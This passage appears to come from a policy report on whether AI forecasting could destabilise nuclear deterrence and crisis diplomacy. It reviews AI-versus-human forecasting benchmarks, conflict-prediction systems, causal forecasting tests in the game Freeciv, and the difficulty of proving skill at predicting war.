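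Secure nuclear forces may also make governments more careful with AI. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states confident in their ability to retaliate have less reason to take risks such as automating early warning. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, may be more tempted. Horowitz is writing about putting AI into nuclear systems, not about forecasting, and accepts that there is little evidence yet. But the same reasoning suggests that a confident government would find it easier to doubt an alarming forecast than a frightened one would.

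### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that retaliatory forces have been safe because countering them costs too much, rather than because it is physically impossible. Pimpale, a researcher at the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, expects that AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country well ahead in AI could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, very accurate missiles, and tens of thousands of space-based interceptors to stop any missiles that survived its first strike.

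At present, the attacker has the advantage in a large nuclear attack. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the defender would have the advantage. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack.

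Current forces fall far short of this plan. In a longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale notes that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success, which together would stop about 24 warheads. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop a North Korean attack, but not a Russian one. If costs fell tenfold, the same money could buy a system ten times the size.

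Pimpale's evidence does not fully support a tenfold reduction. At two rocket companies, research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 percent. If AI eliminated both, production would still take 31 to 51 percent of the original budget, so total costs would fall only two- to threefold. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut production costs by about two-thirds to four-fifths. Some of this may be possible, since production includes a lot of engineering work. For example, a device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

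The plan also needs a long lead in AI. Pimpale estimates that a country would take two to five years to build these forces once it was far enough ahead, but puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the rival were only months behind, AI would soon make its missiles and decoys cheaper too.

### What forecasting adds to the threat

Most of this threat comes from hardware. Horowitz points out that knowing where a mobile launcher is now is not enough to destroy it, because it may move before a missile arrives. If a launcher can drive 20 kilometres in any direction during a missile's 30-minute flight, it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. A forecaster that ruled out half of the possible routes might halve that area. A missile that arrived in 10 minutes would reduce the original area by almost 90 percent without any forecast.

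Forecasting could help an attacker choose when to strike and estimate whether the rival's leaders would order retaliation in time and whether surviving commanders would fire. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions in case a nuclear attack destroys the country. A forecaster might conclude that the letter probably forbids retaliation, but even at 95 percent confidence an attacker would face a 1 in 20 chance of losing its cities.

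The defender may gain more from forecasting than the attacker does. Pimpale considers a surprise attack easiest in peacetime, because Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers at known bases. A few days' warning would let them disperse the launchers and send more submarines to sea. This could make an attack much harder, though the rival might mistake the dispersal for preparations to strike.

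Forecasting may have a greater effect on fear. Rivals can see a government launch thousands of satellites or interceptors, and they have time to respond. Winter-Levy warns that rivals may not notice a sudden improvement in how AI analyses intelligence the government already collects. They may also fail to notice a better AI forecaster, so a government could have an advantage its rivals did not know about, or rivals could fear an advantage that did not exist.

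A credible forecast that a rival could carry out a disarming strike in five years could also cause trouble long before the rival built anything. Pimpale expects threatened states to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time they allow for decisions, and rely more on launching before enemy warheads land. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that states might spread launch authority among more people or build systems that retaliate automatically. Such measures might preserve deterrence, but they would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

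Secure nuclear forces also fail to deter many conflicts. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States had too little at stake to threaten nuclear war convincingly. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with a large lead in AI to win more such conflicts even if its rivals' arsenals remain safe. A forecasting advantage would be easiest to use in these conflicts, because a government that knew which ones its nuclear rivals would stay out of could start them without having to locate those rivals' submarines.

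## How well AI systems forecast in 2026

On public questions, AI forecasters so far only roughly match the best human forecasters. The significance of this result depends on how the tests work and what information the systems had when they answered.

### How an AI forecaster works

The simplest AI forecasters consist of a language model, a news search and a page of instructions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran 65 of them in early 2026 to compare models. The instructions contained a question, the exact rules for settling it and a summary of recent news. Before giving a probability, the model had to write down how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could turn out to be no and one way it could turn out to be yes. The instructions also included a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, to encourage the model to favour the status quo.

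The best systems divide the work into more steps. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a system from the company Cassi AI first breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries. For a question about whether two countries will exchange fire before July, the smaller questions might cover how often they have done so before, where their troops are and whether they have scheduled talks. The system then collects recent pages and discards the irrelevant ones. Several models each make a forecast from the remaining pages, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

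Accurate forecasting seems to depend heavily on finding the right evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater in which each copy of the model chooses its own searches, basing each new search on earlier results. The paper reports that search quality and forecast accuracy were closely related. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for bots, uses several search services at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question.

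A single run is unreliable even with good searches, because it may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate. If single runs scatter around the right probability with a standard deviation of 0.15, the scatter adds 0.15², or about 0.023, to the expected Brier score. Averaging ten independent runs cuts this to about 0.002. Averaging does not remove errors that all the runs share, such as those caused by the same false news report.

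Alur and colleagues tried to improve on the average by having a model read all the forecasts and choose a final answer. This made the results worse because the model gave outliers too much weight. They got better results from a supervising model that found where the copies disagreed and ran new searches to settle those points, for instance by checking a fact or looking up a base rate.

The last step moves forecasts away from 0.5, because Alur and colleagues found that language models stay too close to it. A model might answer 0.6 when the true probability is 0.85, an error that raises the expected Brier score from about 0.13 to 0.19. A common correction raises the odds to some power greater than 1. Squaring them leaves 0.5 unchanged but moves 0.6 (odds of 1.5 to 1) to 0.69 and 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) to 0.94. The builders have to choose the power using past questions, and a correction that suits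 an underconfident model would make an overconfident model's forecasts worse. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, finds that AI forecasters are now sometimes too confident.

Together these steps are worth months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander cites a Metaculus analysis from late 2025 that put specialised forecasters about nine months ahead of ordinary models, and estimates that the lead was about six months in November 2026. After its autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus concluded that differences in design matter much more when everyone uses a leading model. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's own simple bots finished in the top ten.

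### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions cover only events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, no model can have learned the answers in training. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", built from templates and published figures such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events.

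In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. Later results use the Brier Index, calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which always answering 0.5 scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters led by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions and were also ahead on dataset questions. AI systems drew level on dataset questions in May.

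In July, the institute found that several AI systems were probably on par with superforecasters. Cassi's system came closest, with a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as unfavourable to Cassi about 41 percent of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, also too high to rule out equality. A high p-value does not prove equality, since a small test can miss a real difference. The institute said the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

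Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, though by a very small margin. The two had answered different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score from each forecaster's score on the same questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 market questions for which the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, which is better by less than 0.005.

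The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions. In mid-November, Alexander was still relying on the July result.

### FutureEval

Metaculus tests AI forecasters against Pro Forecasters, people it has selected for their forecasting records. Developers enter bots in its seasonal *FutureEval* tournaments and compete for prizes. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them.

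Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, so luck on the shared questions did not affect the choice. It then pooled each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

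A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the bots gave an outcome a probability of 0.50, the professionals would have given it 0.61 at a score of −20 points and 0.506 at −1.25 points.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
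| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

In mid-2025 Metaculus found no clear sign that bots were gaining on the professionals, but by spring 2026 most of the gap had closed. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the 0.26-point gap in summer 2026, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much in about 93.5 percent of such contests. This implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. A lead as large as the professionals' in mid-2025 would have been obvious in either 2026 season, so the results are good evidence that neither side has a large lead on questions of this kind, though one could still have a small lead.

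The professionals still did better as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots did better, at about −2. Adding weak bots lowered a team's score, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. A government that relied on one AI system might therefore get less accurate forecasts than it would expect from the headline comparison.

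### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots compete individually. In September 2025 a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549, the first bot to reach the top ten, according to a press report quoted by the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2025). Preseen, another AI company, came third in spring 2026. Metaculus users then gave bots a 15 percent chance of winning their first Cup that summer. On 20 August a bot called laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. In November Alexander cited the Cup as evidence that AI had caught up.

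Luck can strongly affect the result of a contest with about fifty questions. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the difference between the two teams' scores varied from one question to the next with a standard deviation of about 18 points. If one forecaster were truly better than another by 2 points per question, and the difference between their scores varied by the same amount, the worse forecaster would finish ahead about 22 percent of the time over fifty questions. Reducing this to 5 percent would take about 225 questions. Single forecasters probably vary more than teams, and in a large field many of them have a chance to be lucky.

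The standings changed a lot between seasons. Alexander found that partway through the summer, only two of the humans and two of the bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. One of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. Many contestants are amateurs, and de Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes the recent results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head competitions.

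### Are the comparisons fair to people?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the ForecastBench result. The company's *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone, without the teamwork that had helped the Good Judgment Project, and hardly updated their answers.

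The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time. FutureEval largely avoids this problem because its professionals and bots forecast the same events in the same season. Good Judgment's post cited the professionals' large leads in earlier tournaments as support, but they did not have such a large lead in the two 2026 tournaments. The complaint about teamwork is harder to dismiss, because taking the median of ten people's answers removes some of their individual errors but does not let them correct each other's reasoning. A machine that beat the median might still lose to a team that had spent a week discussing the question.

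Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Machines have an obvious advantage on dataset questions, as the institute agrees, because much of the work is looking up figures and calculating base rates. But some market questions are similar. The institute's examples include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Alur and colleagues make a related complaint about questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings, which have little bearing on policy.

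FutureEval's spring results lend this objection some support. The bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on questions with numeric answers, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. There were only 21 numeric questions and 9 multiple-choice questions, so those two results are uncertain. The bots' deficit on yes-or-no questions was small, down from 14.8 points in mid-2025.

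De Neufville doubts that the distinction between data and judgement matters as much as it seems to. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and a machine can do that analysis. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. This works when somebody has published the evidence, which is usually true for tournament questions.

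### Copying the market price

An AI system could also score well by repeating what people already think. On ForecastBench's market questions, contestants see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays $1 corresponds to a probability of about 36 percent. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices shown to it.

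Dominus examined how much 527 forecasters on ForecastBench improved on the market price. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 on the Brier Index in August 2026, and 442 of the forecasters did significantly worse than that. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Both beat the price when tested alone (p = 0.017 and p = 0.004, respectively), but none of the 527 did demonstrably better than the price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

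Anyone who tests enough forecasters will find some who look good by luck. About 90 of the 527 tested were not clearly worse than the price. If none of these had a real advantage, about two would still look significantly better than the price by chance, and two did. But other people had singled out those two, Cassi and the superforecasters, before Dominus ran the tests, so luck is a less convincing explanation than it would be if they had been picked from the results.

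Simpler systems got most of their accuracy from the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models, which lack the best systems' tools, with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 they would have earned by always answering 0.5. Seeing the price raised their score to 68.1, but they would have scored higher by copying it.

The superforecasters saw the prices too, so this objection does not overturn the finding of parity. One wrote that a price of 36 percent was "about right". A forecast close to the market price is also weak evidence of copying, because two good forecasters should often agree. But the objection affects how much credit either side deserves for its score. A government that wants to know whether a rival's cabinet will order an attack may have no market price to start from, or only one set by traders who know very little.

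A *Financial Times* test, summarised by Good Judgment, shows the same dependence on market data. It compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on American interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning for one decision included a statement that it had relied heavily on market data. Before a rate cut in September 2025, the superforecasters stayed at 100 percent while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90. The superforecasters were right, but the cut was already expected, and forecasting 100 percent instead of 92 improves a Brier score by only 0.0064. Good Judgment says the superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which is better evidence than one meeting.

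### Tests on past events

The *Financial Times* also tested its AI system on decisions that had already happened. Such tests can leak answers, because the model may have read about the outcome in training or a search tool may return a page updated after the event. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests of language models' forecasting almost always use past events, and uses a live tournament instead.

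Even a small leak can distort a close comparison. Suppose a system has a true Brier score of 0.100 but finds the answer to one question in twenty, and so scores a perfect zero on it. Its average falls to 0.095, an improvement about as large as Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions.

In 2025 Alur and colleagues reported that their AIA Forecaster was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench questions, but this claim of parity calls for caution. They had to reconstruct what the system could have known when each question was open, which they found surprisingly hard, so they built a tool to detect leaked information. They also tested the system on events that had not happened yet. That sample was modest, but the system again did nearly as well as heavily traded prediction markets.

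On 1,610 harder questions from prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster was slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than the price alone. This can happen whenever their errors differ. If the market's errors add 0.010 to its Brier score, the AI's add 0.014, and the errors are independent, the errors in a simple average of the two forecasts add only 0.006. A forecaster that is no better than the best existing source can therefore still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Whether those differences are also worth money depends on who else has them.

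ForecastBench, FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup avoid leaked answers by using questions about future events. Researchers therefore have to wait for the answers, and they cannot rerun a test under the same conditions because new information keeps appearing.

### What cheap forecasts change

These live tests support the claim that AI systems match human forecasters on public questions, but not that they surpass them. Equal accuracy at a much lower price would still change what a government can do.

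Anthony Vassalo, who helps direct forecasting at RAND, said in 2025 that human forecasters would need months to give first answers to all the questions such an organisation follows, before updating any of those answers. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour.

At the $8 per forecast that Alexander paid, a government could update its forecasts on 1,000 questions every day for $8,000 a day, or about $2.9 million a year. If a human team charged $20,000 per question, answering each one once would cost $20 million. A government could also ask about places that no analyst is watching. The world's roughly 195 countries form about 18,900 pairs, and forecasting the risk of an armed clash once for each pair would cost about $150,000.

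Watching more places also produces more false alarms. If the forecaster wrongly raised an alarm for one pair of countries in a thousand, each sweep would produce about 19 false alarms. An analyst could quickly dismiss most of them, which would concern countries with no quarrel. But the government would need people to check them, and their time would soon cost more than the forecasts.

Low prices also make it practical to compare options. A government facing a blockade could forecast twenty possible consequences for each of ten responses, and the 200 forecasts would cost about $1,600. De Neufville thinks such comparisons may be more valuable than extra accuracy, because leaders can seldom decide what to do from a single probability.

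AI systems may not match top superforecasters on conditional forecasts. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on them, and experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind. The institute is now using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build and defend civilisations, to test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision. Unlike in a real crisis, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again.

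## Whether AI can forecast wars and rivals far better than people

AI forecasters might stop improving soon after they pass the best human teams, or they might become far more accurate. This depends partly on how much of the future anyone could predict from the evidence available today. War may be especially hard to predict, because the people who make the most important decisions often hide them.

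### The argument for a ceiling

A better forecaster can reduce the uncertainty that comes from ignorance but not the uncertainty that comes from chance. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, and their reason is the role of chance. According to Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that many tasks contain so much "irreducible error" that nobody could do them dramatically better than people already do. Prospect, a British magazine, reports that they also expect AI to stay bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions. Kapoor said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that the two had found major methodological flaws in research on predicting civil wars.

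Sport and cinema provide some evidence for a ceiling on forecasting accuracy. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of events. In a blog post of the same title, Goel reported that the Las Vegas betting market predicted American football scores only 3 percent more accurately than a three-parameter model and 1 percent more accurately than a poll of fans. Since people betting real money barely beat a simple model, the model may already have been close to the ceiling.

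Reeves has since made the same case about AI, and Alexander replied in August 2026 in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. Alexander's main objection is that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, for instance by capping salaries to keep teams evenly matched. Goel and colleagues had tested this objection by looking at games between a winning team and a losing one, where one market's typical error was still 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for a simple model.

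Geopolitics seems more predictable than football. Always answering 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.25. Alexander estimates that markets lower this by 0.04 in sport, while Metaculus's professionals lower it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. But many geopolitical questions are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, so this comparison does not show that anyone could do much better than the professionals. Their score of about 0.12 could be almost entirely due to chance. If every event's true probability were either 86 or 14 percent, a forecaster who knew those probabilities exactly would still score 0.12.

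### Three guesses at the limit

Alexander thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will far surpass top human forecasters, and gives three rough estimates of how good it could get. The estimates use a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. The first assumes the best possible AI would beat the best people by as much as prediction markets beat simple models in 2010. The second uses the lead that Samotsvety, an unusually successful forecasting team, claims over ordinary professionals.

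The third comes from chess, where computers can now beat top players even after giving up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns, about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then assumes a similar gap between AI and the best human forecasters.

To show what these scores would mean, Alexander imagines an event that a prediction market puts at 50 percent, and asks what probability the best possible AI would give it on average if it was going to happen. The last column of the table translates each average into a simple case in which the AI sorts such events into two equal groups, one more likely to happen and one less likely.

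| Basis of the estimate | Score | AI's average forecast for events that happen | Forecasts for the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% | 64% and 36% |
| Samotsvety's lead over professionals | 65 | 56% | 67% and 33% |
| Computers' lead in chess | 85 | 62% | 75% and 25% |

These numbers are very rough. Alexander describes some of them as "napkin-math" that relied increasingly on AI's help. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from its own website, and a reviewer suggested 40 would be more realistic. A score of 40 would cut its lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5 and lower the second estimate from 65 to 45. The estimates also treat geopolitics as a single subject, although Alexander thinks some questions, such as whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, may depend very little on chance. Expertise may help more in forecasting national power than in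 forecasting what a president will decide tonight.

### What gains of this size would do in a crisis

Even the smallest of these gains could change a government's behaviour. In the ten-reef example, a challenger starts seizing reefs once its forecasts are right about 63 percent of the time. An AI that sorted reefs as well as the first row of the table implies would be right 64 percent of the time. In the earlier bargaining example, where there is a 40 percent chance that the rival is unwilling to fight, the same AI would raise the risk of war from zero to about 22 percent. The AI in the last row would raise it from zero to 15 percent.

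A surprise nuclear attack is different because it starts from a much lower probability. Evidence that moves a forecast from 50 to 75 percent triples the odds. If the risk of attack in a tense week is 1 in 1,000, the same evidence raises it to only about 3 in 1,000, far below the 20 percent at which a government with vulnerable forces would strike first. That government would reach 20 percent only if it already thought the risk was about 8 percent. A government with secure forces and a threshold of 80 percent would already have to think the risk was about 57 percent.

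These averages could hide rarer but much larger gains. An AI that learned the answer for certain in 24 percent of cases, and nothing in the others, would also average 62 percent on events that happen. If it sometimes found decisive evidence of an attack, that evidence could raise a government's confidence past any threshold.

### Evidence from systems that forecast conflict

Researchers have been forecasting armed conflict with statistical models for years. One of the best-known systems, VIEWS, makes monthly forecasts of deaths in conflicts, and its team has run contests to improve them. Vesco, Hegre and colleagues (2022), in *United they stand*, describe the first, which asked for changes in violence in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. The organisers asked for changes because models had become good at predicting that a war or a peace would continue, but escalation still surprised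 them, according to PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*. (PRIO is a peace research institute in Oslo.)

In the second contest, 13 teams submitted 23 models before July 2024 to forecast the next twelve months. Each model had to give probabilities for different numbers of deaths, because an average of 10 deaths next month might conceal a small chance of 1,000. PRIO reported that by February 2025 the organisers' own benchmark model was ahead of every entrant, both for whole countries and for smaller areas. In these interim results, as in the finding about football, more sophisticated methods had added little.

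A system can also be good at ranking dangerous places and still raise mostly false alarms. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports that, given one place that suffered an attack on civilians and one that did not, VIEWS ranked the first as more dangerous 90 percent of the time. But its average precision, roughly the share of its alarms that proved correct, was only 14 percent. On the Brier score, even a forecast of no change was competitive with far more complex models.

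Language models could do better because they can read about threats, negotiations and quarrels within a government. That advantage may be smaller where few reporters work. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, counted about 64 English-language news articles per violent event or protest in Israel and 0.3 in Myanmar. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 forecast whether deaths would rise sharply in 22 countries, they did worse overall than a simple regression that did not use the country's identity. In the seven least-covered conflicts, Llama predicted escalation every time. Both models are now obsolete and had no search tools, so today's AI forecasters would probably do better.

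### Language models and the Iran war

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five newer models on the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. They picked 11 moments between 27 February, the day before the first strikes, and 6 March. They gave the models the news published before each moment and asked 42 questions about what would happen next.

On 27 February the models generally recognised that the crisis was moving towards war. But when Li and colleagues asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave a lot of weight to reported progress in the Geneva talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave diplomacy a much lower chance, reasoning that Washington could not easily withdraw such a large deployment without losing credibility.

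The models did best on economic consequences, such as whether gas prices would rise after Qatar stopped production, with an average score of 0.79. A perfect score is 1, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.5. They scored 0.67 on the spread of the war to other countries and on Iran's leadership. After nine countries had become involved and Israel had invaded Lebanon, they averaged only 0.55 on whether the war would widen further.

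Unlike the Brier score, these scores reward exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely can expect to score 0.70 by answering 100 percent but only 0.58 by answering 70 percent. Li and colleagues picked the 11 moments in hindsight, and no people answered the same questions for comparison. All 42 questions concerned one war, so a single misjudgement could have affected many answers. The results fit the view that AI is better at tracing the effects of a decision than at predicting the decision itself, but they cannot establish it.

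### Claims of early warning

The Special Competitive Studies Project in the United States and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre in Britain interviewed officials, academics and companies for *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025). The review found no AI system that could reliably predict when and where a crisis would break out. It compared crisis prediction with weather forecasting, where even a rare cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms that scientists understand well. Wars have fewer precedents and can depend on one person's impulse. The Arab Spring, for example, began after a Tunisian fruit seller set himself on fire, and no intelligence agency would have been watching him.

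Balakrishnan and colleagues expect AI to be more useful for tracking the conditions that make war likely and for working out what might follow a shock. Their report came out before AI forecasters matched top humans on public questions, so its assessment of the technology is dated. But data are still scarce, and individuals are still hard to predict.

They also mention that the technology company Rhombus Power used AI to make "reportedly accurate" predictions of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. No one seems to have checked this claim independently. To assess it, outsiders would need the exact forecast, its date and probability, and every other warning the company gave. Otherwise, luck is hard to rule out. If 20 companies each had a 20 percent chance of guessing correctly, about four would have been right. The American and British governments also warned of the invasion publicly, so a late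 prediction might have repeated their warnings.

### Why skill at predicting war is hard to prove

A skilled forecaster of war could take decades to prove its skill. Suppose 2 in 100 crises end in war, and a forecaster correctly gives the most dangerous tenth an 11 percent chance of war and the rest 1 percent. This would be very valuable to a government, but the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.0187, barely better than the 0.0196 for answering 2 percent every time. The forecaster would need roughly 1,100 crises to have even a 50 percent chance of showing that the difference was not luck.

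Counting correct warnings is not much easier. A forecaster that detects only 60 percent of invasions would still catch five out of five about 8 percent of the time. It would take six catches in a row to bring the chance of such a run below 5 percent, and the forecaster would also need a record of few false alarms. By the time six comparable invasions had happened, its builders would have replaced the underlying model many times.

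A government would therefore have to judge an AI's skill at predicting war partly from indirect evidence, such as its success at predicting elections, ceasefires and small clashes. The more a war differs from these events, the weaker this evidence is. For the same reason, sceptics cannot easily prove that AI forecasters lack this skill.

### What would happen if a government acted differently

Governments also need to know how their own choices would affect a rival. A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if, for example, the United States sends an aircraft carrier, while a causal forecast estimates how much sending it would change the outcome.

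Attacks can be more common in crises where the United States sends an aircraft carrier, even if sending one makes an attack less likely. Suppose half of crises are dangerous, and a carrier lowers the chance of attack in them from 40 percent to 30. The other half are mild, and a carrier lowers the chance from 4 percent to 3. If the United States sends carriers to 80 percent of dangerous crises and 20 percent of mild ones, attacks follow in about 25 percent of the crises where it sends a carrier and 11 percent of those where it does not. A forecaster could report both figures correctly and still leave a president thinking that carriers provoke attacks.

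One remedy that experts suggested to Alexander is to forecast every combination of the other important conditions and compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team. At $8 per forecast, an AI could cover them all for about $8,200. But the method would not correct for a condition that nobody thought to include.

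The Forecasting Research Institute can check causal forecasts in the computer game Freeciv. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) described experiments that changed one thing in a saved game, such as giving a civilisation 500 gold. In a larger November study with the same title, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused eight games at turn 60 and replayed each 1,000 times. If a city fell in 300 of the replays, the true probability was about 30 percent. Replaying a game therefore shows how much of its future depends on chance, which nobody can measure for a real crisis.

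On most kinds of question, none of the 24 language models the researchers tested did as well as simple forecasts based on the other games. The exception was rare events, on which nine models beat the base rate. Even so, all 24 greatly overestimated how likely these events were, with average forecasts ranging from 13 to 34 percent when the true probability averaged about 2 percent. When given a true fact about the future, the models usually changed their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. A government using a forecaster with these faults could greatly overestimate the risk of a rare attack, or correctly expect a threat to deter a rival but badly misjudge how much.

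These results probably understate what the best AI forecasters can do. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning settings where they could, and the models had not seen the other games used to calculate the base rates. More capable models also did much better in a separate epidemic simulation, where all 23 models with complete answers made useful adjustments for a vaccination campaign. But vaccines work through a well-understood mechanism, whereas opponents in a war respond to each other. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, so they may be easier to predict than human rivals.

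### Rising powers and AI progress

A rival's long-term growth is also hard to forecast. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models often made worse long-range forecasts when growth was accelerating and might suddenly stop, as American house prices did in the 2000s. The models extended the trend too far, and their highest estimates were too high. A model that overestimated a rising power's economic growth in this way could give a rival state a false reason for preventive war.

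Lee and colleagues' November study found the opposite in Freeciv. Over 150 turns, 56 percent of results were higher than a level that models had given a 25 percent chance of being exceeded. More capable models did better. The two studies suggest that long-range growth forecasts are unreliable, but not that they err in a consistent direction.

AI progress is an exception, because both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. In Alexander's example, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving, that year, one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions.

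One such miss proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty. Five independent events that each had a 10 percent chance would all happen only one time in 100,000, but forecasts of AI progress are not independent. If the whole field advances faster than expected, forecasters will be wrong about many questions at once. Some experts told Alexander they did not think forecasters were doing anything wrong.

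A record of underestimating AI progress makes low forecasts less reassuring, which could lead a government to sabotage AI projects. In the earlier example, a government gains from sabotage once the chance of a decisive shift in power is above 14 percent. If events that forecasters put at 5 percent had happened 20 percent of the time, a careful government would treat a 5 percent forecast as 20 percent and might attack.

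The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than American intelligence had expected, according to *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026). To predict the test, an AI forecaster would have had to estimate both how hard the bomb was to build and how much the Soviets were hiding.

### Rivals who hide, deceive or read the forecast

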